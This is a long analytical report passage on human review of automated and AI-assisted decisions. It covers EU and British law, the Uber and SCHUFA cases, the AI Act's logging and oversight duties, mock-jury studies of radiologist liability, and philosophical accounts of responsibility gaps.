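PPC Land reports that Austria's data protection authority ruled automated credit scoring indicators unlawful in September 2025, and that a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores two months later. In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on people before visiting their homes. In the Netherlands, the foundation WIE International has brought a further claim against Uber on behalf of people who have driven for the company in seven countries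 since December 2020.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also make clear that a company may leave a decision to software even if a person could have made it. If the proposal becomes law, some companies will have less need to argue that a person was involved.

### What persuaded the judges

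Courts and regulators have looked at several kinds of evidence when deciding whether a person was really involved.

| Evidence | How courts and regulators treated it |
|---|---|
| A protocol requiring two employees to agree | Persuaded the Amsterdam District Court but not the Court of Appeal |
| An interview before the decision | Persuaded the Court of Appeal in the fourth driver's case |
| Examples or numbers of drivers heard | The Court of Appeal noted that Uber had none |
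| Power to overrule the software | Essential in the AP's draft guidance, if reviewers really use it |
| Refusal in almost all cases after a low score | Led the CJEU to treat the score as the decision |
| A privacy statement describing automated decisions | Counted against Uber |

None of this evidence shows why a reviewer made her decision, or whether she understood the recommendation. The interview is the most useful evidence because it can give her facts that the software did not have. A driver might explain that he cancelled six rides because his phone kept losing its connection. But an interviewer can listen to the driver and follow the software anyway, and her acceptance rate alone would not show whether she had done so.

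### The incentive to stage a review

Critics can object that companies could use these rulings as a guide to faking a review. A platform could have someone phone each driver, ask two scripted questions and send a letter with details copied from the software. Ten thousand ten-minute calls would take about 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one employee. If a court wanted evidence that reviewers sometimes overruled the software, the platform could reverse a few account closures at random, and its figures would look like those of Reviewer A, described earlier.

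A convincing human review can protect a company from a fine and also spare it from having to explain its software. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Article 15(1)(h) covers only decisions that are solely automated. The fourth driver, who got an interview, therefore had no right under it to an explanation of the software that had flagged the account. Metikoš criticises this result because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision even when a person makes the final call. He prefers the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 ordered an explanation even though the decision was not fully automated.

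The SCHUFA ruling limits what a company can gain by staging a human review. If a lender nearly always follows a credit agency's score, the agency owes an explanation no matter how many people at the lender sign the refusal. It is less clear whether the same reasoning applies to a company like Uber, which runs both the software and the review, because the CJEU was concerned about the gap that arises when one company has the information and another makes the final decision.

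The objection is a good reason not to treat any single item in the table as conclusive, but the interviews can still be useful. Even in a scripted call, the driver can mention the lost connection, and a record of the call would show that he did. If nobody then checked the connection log, a court would have better evidence of a sham than it had against Uber in 2023. Reversing closures at random also has a drawback, because it puts some drivers who committed fraud back on the road.

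### Written reasons for platform workers

The EU has since removed much of the incentive for platforms to stage human reviews of decisions about drivers and couriers. The Platform Work Directive (2024) covers decisions that automated systems support as well as those they make alone, so involving a person no longer cancels the right to an explanation. It protects self-employed workers as well as employees. Outside platform work, the EU's AI Act partly fills the same gap for some high-risk systems.

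The directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give the worker written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a precise written reply. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation.

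The directive also requires platforms to give the people who oversee automated decisions the training and authority to override them. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline these reviewers for overriding a decision, which addresses the kind of pressure alleged at naviHealth.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write these duties into national law. Unlike the GDPR, a directive generally does not bind private companies until a country has done so. A driver in a country that missed the deadline can still use Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR against Uber, but usually cannot sue the company under the directive itself.

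Software can still write the reasons, just as a bank can pre-fill its officers' reason box. The reply to a worker's request for review is harder to prepare in advance. If he writes that his phone lost its connection, a precise reply has to address that claim, and he can check whether it does.

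## What European and British legislation requires of logs, reviewers and explanations

Outside platform work, the main EU law on supervising automated recommendations is the AI Act of 2024. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" AI, which includes systems for credit scoring, recruitment and some police work, as well as AI in products such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. In the loan example, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

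Four articles deal with logs, reviewers and explanations, and none of them requires the loan officer to record why she accepted or rejected a recommendation. Several of the systems described earlier would fall outside the Act. It defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A European insurer could therefore run something like Cigna's PxDx without meeting any of these duties.

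### What the logs must contain

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and let the provider and the deployer monitor how it performs. The article does not list which events to record. Overrides could be included, since a rise in overrides may mean the system is failing. But a provider could plausibly argue that inputs, scores and error messages are enough, especially if the bank's officers enter their decisions in a separate program.

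The article is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watch list. Logs for these systems must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. A log could meet this minimum without showing whether those people confirmed or rejected the match. An auditor also could not use a log that met only the minimum to look for faces the system missed, because it would include only input that produced a match.

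### What reviewers must be able to do

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's edition of the amended Act, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that people can oversee. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, reviewers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
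- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

The first and third items cover much of what an officer needs to understand a recommendation. If she can interpret a score and knows the system's limitations, she can probably say what the recommendation is based on and how it might be wrong. The list does not require her to know what would change the recommendation.

The duty is to make understanding possible, and a provider could largely meet it with a clear manual and a working override button. The article does not require anyone to check whether the officer understood a particular recommendation. Providers also have little control over the causes of automation bias. They can warn reviewers about it, but the employer sets the workload. A doctor who signs fifty denials in ten seconds may know about automation bias and still have no time to read a file.

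As an extra safeguard for remote biometric identification, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Separate checks make it less likely that both people will confirm a false match. Suppose each of two officers would wrongly confirm one false match in ten. If they work apart and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only one false match in a hundred. If the second officer sees the first one's answer and copies it half the time, the figure rises to 5.5 in a hundred. Even officers who work apart will make some of the same mistakes, because they are looking at the same blurred photograph. The log would contain two names whether or not their judgments were independent.

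EU or national lawmakers may waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. Police and border forces are obvious users of this technology, so the exception could cover many of the cases the rule seems designed for.

### What deployers must do

*Article 26*, in the European Commission's edition, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". Deployers must also support those people, follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and report serious incidents. They must tell people when a system in one of the Act's listed fields of use helps to make decisions about them.

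A company can document most of this without recording any decision in detail. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that companies assume an organisational chart proves oversight. It recommends naming the reviewer and documenting her authority, what should prompt her to intervene, where she can escalate a problem and what happens when the system behaves abnormally. These records are much better evidence than a chart, but a bank could have all of them and still not know why the reviewer approved a given loan.

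Deployers must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. That is short for a credit decision, because a dispute can last for years. CK, the Austrian who was refused a phone contract, waited more than five years between her first court victory and the CJEU's judgment. The retention period must also suit the system's purpose, so a bank would struggle to justify deleting the logs for a five-year loan after six months. Data protection law may limit how long deployers can keep logs, because it generally requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. Banks must keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

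Article 26 comes closest to requiring records of individual cases in its rules for police who run facial recognition on existing footage. They must document each use in the police file, and may not base a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone solely on the system's output. The article does not specify what the file should contain about the officer's assessment of the match.

### The right to an explanation

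Under *Article 86* (European Commission), someone refused a loan could ask the bank for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must be based on the system's output, affect the person legally or in a similarly serious way, and, in the person's view, harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers the fields of use listed in the Act except critical infrastructure, and applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

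The right in Article 86 does not depend on software having made the decision alone, unlike the GDPR right that Uber's drivers relied on. The fourth driver, who lost because someone at Uber had held an interview, would have had a better claim under it, but Uber could still have argued that software built from dozens of fraud rules was not AI.

The article gives banks a practical reason to record the main elements of a decision, since they cannot explain those elements without knowing what they were. But it does not require banks to record them when the decision is made. A bank could wait for a complaint, read the file and reply that the applicant's debts were too high for her income. That may be a sound justification even if the officer looked only at the score. The bank would find it harder to explain the system's role honestly. If its officers almost never depart from the score, calling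 the score "one of several factors" would be misleading, and only records of their decisions would show how rarely they depart from it.

The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively. An explanation written after the decision often meets that standard, because an applicant can dispute the amount of her debts regardless of who identified them or when. But it is inadequate if she wants to argue that nobody considered her circumstances.

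### When the duties begin

Almost none of these requirements are in force yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules on high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Articles 12, 14 and 26, for listed uses such as credit scoring and recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
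| The same articles, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance by systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026, but see below |

A system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. A bank that buys a scoring model in November 2027 and leaves it largely unchanged may never have to comply, which gives the bank a reason not to improve the model. Only systems intended for public authorities must comply by a fixed date even if their design stays the same.

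On a literal reading, no bank yet owes anyone an explanation under Article 86. The right to an explanation is already in force on paper, because Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules and *Article 113* sets a general starting date of 2 August 2026. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that the Omnibus left dates it did not mention unchanged. However, the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027, and the exemption for older systems is worded broadly enough to cover Article 86 too. Until a court settles the point, a rejected applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR.

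The Omnibus also weakened a general duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it. Now they have to take measures to support their staff's learning. High-risk systems must still have competent reviewers.

Guidance from the European Commission could fill some of the gaps. The draft it released on 19 May 2026 helps companies work out whether a system is high-risk, according to Duball in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. It does not cover how to oversee one. The Omnibus requires further guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, but not on Article 86. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody explains how to provide a competent reviewer or enforce the requirement. The complaint about enforcement is overstated, because authorities will be able to fine deployers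 that breach Article 26 once it applies.

### The supervisor's checklist

The European Data Protection Supervisor published much more practical advice in May 2026. EU institutions can use its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* to assess how well they oversee automated systems, including those that only make recommendations.

| Subject | AI Act, Articles 12, 14 and 26 | EDPS checklist |
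|---|---|---|
| Overrides | Reviewers must be able to override | Record and analyse every override |
| Reviewers' errors | No specific test of reviewers | Insert false anomalies and measure how quickly and accurately reviewers respond |
| Second reviewer | For remote biometric identification, with exceptions | For all high-impact decisions, with rates of agreement documented |
| Workload | "Necessary support" | A maximum for each shift |
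| Logs | Keep for at least six months | Audit a fixed share, such as 10% |

The checklist also recommends periodically testing how reviewers decide without the system, which would show whether their skills are declining.

One item, clear evidence that "all decisions are traceable to the underlying grounds and justification used", goes further than anything in the AI Act. An institution could probably meet this requirement by storing a model explanation with each decision, without knowing what the reviewer thought, because the item appears under "explainability", beside one on summarising the system's logic. The wording itself, though, sounds like a duty to record the reviewer's reasons.

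Some of the measures would reveal more than others. Reviewers A and B had the same override frequency, which the checklist offers as a performance indicator, but inserting anomalies would show the difference between them. A 10% audit is useful but can miss rare problems. If 20 of 10,000 decisions contain the same serious error, a random sample of 1,000 will include two of them on average, but has a 12% chance of including none. The auditor also has to recognise the error, which is easier if the reviewer wrote down what she relied on.

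In its September 2025 paper, the EDPS proposed presuming that a process is automated wherever reviewers rely heavily on recommendations. The organisation should then treat the system as though it were acting alone. The EDPS also defined meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions. Under that definition, Reviewer A's oversight was not meaningful, because her random overrides led to more wrong decisions. She could still meet every requirement of Article 14 if she had the training, the authority and a working override button.

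Neither document is binding. The checklist is not a test of legal compliance, and the paper expressly avoids interpreting the law. The EDPS has no power over banks, hospitals or national police forces, although they may copy its methods.

### Meaningful involvement in Britain

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Instead, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the British version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since February 2026. The old article prohibited most significant decisions made solely by software. The new ones generally allow them if the organisation provides safeguards, with tighter limits on the use of sensitive data such as health records.

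Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about the decision, let them give their side, let them obtain human intervention and let them contest the result. It does not require these safeguards if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, so British companies have the same incentive to stage a review as Uber had in Amsterdam.

Article 22A makes "meaningful human involvement" the test but does not fully define it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics, as in credit scoring. If a credit score largely determines the outcome, a bank will find it harder to argue that its officer's involvement was meaningful. Article 22D lets a minister specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement, so the government could exclude the bulk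 signing of unread files without passing new primary legislation.

The four articles do not require reviewers to record their reasons either. But data protection law requires organisations to demonstrate that they comply, and a bank that claims meaningful human involvement needs better evidence than a logged user name and time.

On 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reported that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not meaningful involvement. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, explains that the committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission and enough time to act on their view.

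A British example in the EDPS's 2025 paper shows why authority matters. In 2020, the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

The committee's standard is demanding, and organisations would probably need a judgement-first procedure to show that their reviewers met it. The committee also called for an AI Bill and an independent oversight body, but its recommendations do not bind the government. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the deadline for a reply has passed without any commitments.

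### What an official must find out

An older British rule bears more directly on what a reviewer knows. In 1976, voters in Tameside elected a council that opposed an existing plan to end selection by ability in the area's schools, and the Education Secretary ordered the council to carry out the plan anyway. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against the minister because he had no adequate basis for finding that the council was acting unreasonably. In his judgment, reported in 1977, Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had put the right question to himself and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The requirement to do both is known as the Tameside duty, and it applies to public decision-makers generally.

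In *AI in local decision making*, the law firm Browne Jacobson applies the duty to AI. A council may struggle to show that it decided properly if it cannot explain where the important inputs to a decision came from, or how good and relevant they were. For example, if a housing officer ranked homeless applicants with a tool that used two-year-old addresses, and never asked how current the data was, an applicant could argue that she had not taken reasonable steps to inform herself. On this argument, a court would examine what the official knew about both the system and the applicant.

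*Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* places the duty within the courts' review of whether a decision was rational, which is a lenient standard. Courts generally let the authority decide how much to investigate, and step in only if no reasonable authority would have been satisfied with the inquiries made. An officer who relied on a recent independent test of the tool would probably meet the duty without understanding the model. The duty binds only public bodies, and courts enforce it only if someone sues.

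Equality law can require more. In 2020, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached its duty to consider equality by never checking whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of the software confidential, but the court did not accept this as an excuse.

British courts are also wary of reasons given after the decision. In *Ermakov* (1996), Westminster council gave a homeless applicant one reason for refusing him and later gave the court a different one, and the Court of Appeal would not let it rely on the second. A council is therefore much better placed if it records an official's reasons, and what she knew about the system, at the time of the decision than if it reconstructs them for a hearing.

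### Whether such rules legitimise bad systems

Ben Green argues that laws of this kind may do harm. Crick reports that Green reviewed 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms and found that many relied on people to do things that the evidence suggests they cannot do reliably. The policies may then reassure the public about systems that are flawed or should not exist. The same problem arose in the private sector with Cigna's denials, where a doctor's signature made a coding mismatch look like a medical judgement. In Britain, involving a reviewer can even remove legal safeguards, so a reviewer who appears to oversee a system but cannot may leave people worse off than if there were no reviewer.

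Much of the evidence supports Green's first point. Barot's (2024) review for the French data protection authority, *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, describes an experiment in which clinicians chose treatments for fictional psychiatric patients. Those who saw an AI's recommendations did about as well as those who did not, and both groups did worse than the AI alone. Incorrect recommendations made the clinicians' choices worse.

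The main reply to Green is that organisations can test and improve oversight. Barot finds that people follow an algorithm more closely when they have very little time, and that blame for departing from it can have the same effect. Employers can change both the time pressure and the blame. They can also measure the result, as the EDPS recommends, by inserting errors and counting how many their reviewers catch.

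This reply is right, but it does not justify rules that never require such a test. Judgement-first procedures had mixed results in experiments, so an organisation cannot assume that a method that worked elsewhere will work for its own staff.

Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it and produce evidence that its form of oversight works. If the evidence is poor, the agency could drop the system, or automate the decision openly and give people the safeguards that apply to automated decisions. Article 14 could support a similar rule, because it requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system. In its guidelines on that article, the Commission could ask providers and deployers how many errors their reviewers catch in tests.

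## Missed findings in radiology and who is held responsible

A radiologist can miss a brain bleed even when using an AI system that meets every requirement of Article 14. In the United States, a jury may then decide whether she is to blame. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that radiology has few legal precedents on how AI affects that decision, and most malpractice claims settle out of court. Researchers have therefore studied the question with mock jurors.

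### The same mistake in five versions

In June 2025, the psychologist Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his team published a randomised experiment in *NEJM AI* in which 1,334 American adults each judged one of two hypothetical lawsuits. In the first, a patient arrives at an emergency department with stroke symptoms. Doctors can treat many strokes with t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots, but it makes bleeding worse, so they first order a CT scan to check for bleeding. The radiologist misses a bleed, the patient gets t-PA, and the bleed causes irreversible brain damage. In the second, the radiologist misses a lung cancer and the patient dies.

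Each juror read one of five versions, chosen at random. The radiologist's mistake and the injury were the same in all five. The table shows how many jurors sided with the patient by answering that the radiologist had not met her duty of care.

| What jurors learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was used | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
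| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In both cases, the radiologist fared worse when the AI had correctly flagged the finding she missed. When the AI had missed it too, she fared only slightly better than in the version without AI, and the differences could easily be due to chance.

Telling jurors about the AI's error rates made them much more lenient in the bleed case. The changes in the cancer case were small enough to be due to chance. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) quotes Bernstein's explanation that people tend to think AI is "magic and gets everything perfect". Some jurors may have overcorrected, though. If half of the flags are false alarms, a flagged patient has an even chance of bleeding, which is a strong reason to look again before anyone gives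 the patient t-PA.

Disclosing error rates also did little to change the radiologist's incentives. In the bleed case without disclosure, 50.0% of jurors blamed her when she repeated the AI's mistake and 72.9% when she rejected its correct flag, a ratio of about 0.7. With error rates disclosed, both figures fell, to 34.0% and 48.8%, but the ratio was still about 0.7, so siding with the AI remained the safer choice. This ratio is the *k* from the bail calculation, the share of the blame that remains with a reviewer who follows a bad recommendation.

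*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reported a similar pattern in an earlier experiment on treatment. In it, 2,000 American adults judged a case in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice and the patient was harmed. When the AI had advised standard care, participants blamed doctors less for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. Legal scholars had mostly worried instead that doctors would be liable for following unusual advice.

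The mock jurors read a short text alone. They heard no expert witnesses and did not deliberate, so the differences between versions are more informative than the percentages. Many countries also don't use juries for these cases. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that court-appointed experts determine liability in some systems. An expert who knows how often such software raises false alarms might judge a rejected flag less harshly.

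### Reading the scan twice

Bernstein's team then varied the radiologist's procedure in a study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. In the study, 282 people judged the bleed case with a correct AI flag. For half of them, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. For the others, she read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards, a judgement-first procedure. She reported no bleeding in every reading.

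*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports in its abstract that 106 of 142 jurors told about a single reading (about 75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 told about two (53%). The true difference is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the lower figure is close to the rate for a radiologist who had no AI, so the second reading roughly offset the increase in jurors siding with the patient when the radiologist had AI.

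The experiment cannot show whether jurors gave the radiologist credit for extra effort or for forming her own view first. A third version, in which she looked twice after seeing the flag, would distinguish between these explanations. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* confirms that the study did not examine the jurors' reasons.

The two radiologists saw the same flag, gave the same wrong answer and caused the same injury. In a real trial, the only evidence distinguishing them might be a log entry showing that one of them entered "no bleed" at 10:41, before the flag arrived at 10:42. That entry would prove that she answered without the AI, but not that she studied the scan. If the hospital's software overwrote her first answer, she would have trouble proving that she entered one before the flag arrived.

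In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says practices face a trade-off because a second reading takes time but lowers liability. A second reading may not also protect patients. Physicians who judged heart sounds before seeing the AI's answer did not catch more of a failing AI's errors, so a hospital that adopts double reading could win more lawsuits while still missing as many bleeds.

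### Whether the flag should count against her

Jurors had some good reasons to blame the radiologist more when the AI had flagged the bleed. She had ignored a warning, which is worse than missing a bleed without one. The flag also suggests that the bleed was visible enough to find.

When jurors consider an AI's flag, they already know it was right. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to defend a miss once someone has pointed out the abnormality and even lay jurors can see it. If the hospital stores the AI's output, a miss is even harder to defend, because the flag shows jurors the abnormality. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently on the images.

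Jurors also don't see the many flags that radiologists rightly reject. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* compared an AI's results on its own with those of radiologists who used it. The AI raised a false alarm on 12.65% of scans without bleeding, and the radiologists on 0.17%. However, the radiologists missed 12 bleeds, all of which the AI had detected.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed. At those rates, the AI would flag about 114 of the 900 normal scans, and the radiologists would correctly dismiss about 112 of those flags. They would also wrongly dismiss about one flag that marked a real bleed. A radiologist with this record is right more than 99% of the time when she dismisses a flag, but the jury hears only about the case she got wrong.

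### Authority without knowledge

Since Aristotle, philosophers have usually held that a person is responsible for what happened only if she had some control over it and knew, or was in a position to know, what she was doing. Oversight rules focus on control by giving reviewers the authority to override AI recommendations. A change to the bleed case shows why that authority is not enough.

Suppose the AI correctly flags a bleed on the scan and the software stores the flag, but a fault keeps it off the radiologist's screen. She has full authority to report a bleed. She reads the scan carefully, sees no bleed and reports none. The log contains a correct flag followed by a contrary report, as it would if she had seen the flag and ignored it.

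Like Herbert, the personnel manager, she is not responsible for what she could not have known, so she cannot be blamed for ignoring the flag. She may still be responsible for missing the bleed, if a competent radiologist would have found it. The standard given to mock jurors in the *Nature Health* study was the care and skill "ordinarily used by radiologists", and the radiologists in the emergency study missed about one bleed in a hundred even with AI. A single miss is therefore weak evidence of negligence, yet more than half of the jurors found against the radiologist in the version with no AI.

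Ignorance excuses the radiologist only if she is not to blame for it. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith discusses a doctor who harms a premature baby with too much oxygen because he hasn't read the journal that would have warned him. He is at fault for his earlier failure to read it. The radiologist would likewise be to blame for her ignorance if she had switched off the AI's notifications because they annoyed her, but if the hospital had switched them off without telling her, the hospital would be at fault.

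### The responsibility gap

Sometimes nobody seems to meet both conditions. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that this happens with machines that learn. Normally, a manufacturer is responsible for how its product behaves because it designed that behaviour, and an operator is responsible because she can predict and direct it. But a learning system develops rules that neither of them wrote or can foresee. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of what they do.

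The mock trial has no such gap, because the AI was right and a human made the mistake. A better example is a hospital that uses AI to decide which scans radiologists read first. Suppose the AI has learned to associate a certain scanner with healthy outpatients, so it puts a bleeding patient's scan from that scanner at the back of the queue, where it waits for three hours. Nobody chose that rule, and the radiologist reads the scan correctly when it reaches her.

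One objection is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they can't predict exactly how it will turn out. The owner of a dangerous dog can be responsible for a bite without foreseeing whom it will bite. The hospital knew that the AI would sometimes misplace an urgent scan, and it could have set a maximum wait for every patient. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) argues that Matthias relies on too narrow an idea of responsibility. People can demand an explanation from the hospital, or require it to change its practice, even if nobody deserves blame.

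These objections narrow the gap but don't close it. If the hospital had tested the system well and set sensible limits, and a patient still died because of an error nobody could have foreseen, blaming someone would be unfair. The patient's family would still need compensation, and the law can provide it without finding fault, as it often does for defective products.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different danger, that people will find someone to blame too easily. She used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system she had little control over fails, which protects the system and the company behind it much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected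 and suddenly left the pilots to fly the plane by hand. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' errors rather than on the automation that had left them with little practice for that situation.

The jury results partly fit this description. Jurors blamed the radiologist more when the AI was correct, but did not reliably blame her less when it was mistaken. However, they could not have blamed anyone else, because they were asked only whether she had met her duty of care. Research in *JAMA Health Forum* provides better support. According to Bettelheim, it found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

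Elish's concept describes a pattern of blame but is not a test of when the blame is unfair. Radiologists also have much more control than a pilot who has seconds to recover a falling plane. A radiologist who has time to examine a flagged scan but dismisses the flag without looking deserves blame, even if blaming her suits the software company.

Blaming only the reviewer also misses a chance to fix the system. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, argues that the purpose of accountability is to improve future behaviour. If a court tries only the radiologist, it could sanction her without anyone learning that the hospital's screens fail to show some of the flags.

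### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a test for the whole arrangement in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), though they wrote mainly about autonomous weapons and self-driving cars. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the idea to the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that a person is responsible for an action when the mechanism that produces it is her own and responds to reasons.

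Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned these into two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires a system, including the people in it, to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. A sign of bleeding is a decisive reason to withhold t-PA from the stroke patient, so the system should withhold the drug whenever a bleed is detected. Tracing requires at least one person who designs or operates the system to understand what it can do and accept that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects.

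When the flag never reaches the radiologist's screen, the tracking condition fails because the AI has responded to the bleed but the arrangement as a whole has not. Giving the radiologist more authority would not help. The tracing condition also fails, though less obviously, because the developer's engineers and the radiologist each meet only half of it. The engineers may know the AI's error rates but know nothing about this hospital, while the radiologist accepts responsibility for her report but has never learned how often the flags are wrong.

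It is often unclear whose reasons the system should track. The hospital has a reason to read scans quickly, and a system that responded perfectly to that reason might give radiologists too little time. Tracing, by contrast, is too easy to satisfy on paper, since a hospital could have each radiologist sign a form stating that she understands the AI. Liu and Xu concede that meaningful human control has no universally accepted definition and is more a philosophy of control than a theory anyone can apply directly. It can still help find where an arrangement failed, which a verdict on one doctor does not do.

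### Dividing responsibility for one bleed

The same missed bleed can lead to quite different conclusions, depending on who controlled what and what they could have known.

| What happened | Radiologist | Hospital | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| She saw the flag, had enough time and dismissed it without looking again | Most of the responsibility | Little, unless it knew that she did this often | Little, because the AI worked |
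| The flag was stored but never displayed | None for ignoring the flag, possibly some for missing the bleed | Responsible if it never tested the display | Responsible if its software caused the fault |
| She saw the flag but had one minute per scan and no information on false alarms | Some, especially if she could have refused the pace | Most, because it set the pace | Some, if it withheld the error rates |

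An investigator would need to know when the flag appeared on the radiologist's screen, how long the scan was open, how many scans she had to read that day, and what the hospital knew about the AI's errors. A log containing only the flag and the final report would be the same in all three rows.

The share of an AI's flags that are false alarms depends on how common the condition is among the hospital's patients. With the AI from the emergency study, about 54% of flags would be false alarms if one scan in ten showed a bleed, and about 87% if one in fifty did. The hospital therefore can't rely on the rate in a product brochure, and it is best placed to measure its own rate and tell its radiologists.

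Radiologists disagree about who should be liable when AI causes harm. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% expected radiologists to take legal responsibility for an AI's harmful results, and another 41% preferred to share it with the manufacturer. In November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, called for laws to protect doctors when AI products injure patients despite being used as intended (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs' AI angst*). Under the AMA's policy, hospitals and others that require doctors to use a particular product should be responsible for the harmful errors that result. The AMA's framework also targets indemnification clauses, which make customers cover a vendor's legal losses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

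These proposals mostly address harm caused by faulty AI, so they would be less help to the radiologist in the mock trial, whose AI was right. Her best defence might be that the hospital had given her too many false alarms and too little time, but the proposals would help her only if a court treated those conditions as part of the product's failure.

### Whether accountability makes people check

People often argue that reviewers will check more carefully if they are held responsible. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students flew a simulated aircraft with an automated aid that sometimes failed to report a problem and sometimes gave a wrong instruction. The researchers told some students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards. Students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy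 of their decisions missed fewer problems and followed fewer wrong instructions. Accountability for other parts of the task did not have the same benefit, so students seem to have paid attention to whatever they expected to justify.

The result may not carry over to experts. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly a similar simulation, and telling them they were accountable made no clear difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked more and made fewer errors. But an experiment cannot assign people that feeling, and the more conscientious pilots may have been more careful anyway.

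Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the wider research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that only some kinds of accountability encourage careful thought. People think more self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to someone who is well informed, wants accuracy, and has views they can't guess. It also helps if that person has a legitimate reason to ask and will judge how they decided, not just how things turned out. People tend to conform to the other person's views if they can guess them, and to defend their choice if they have already committed to it.

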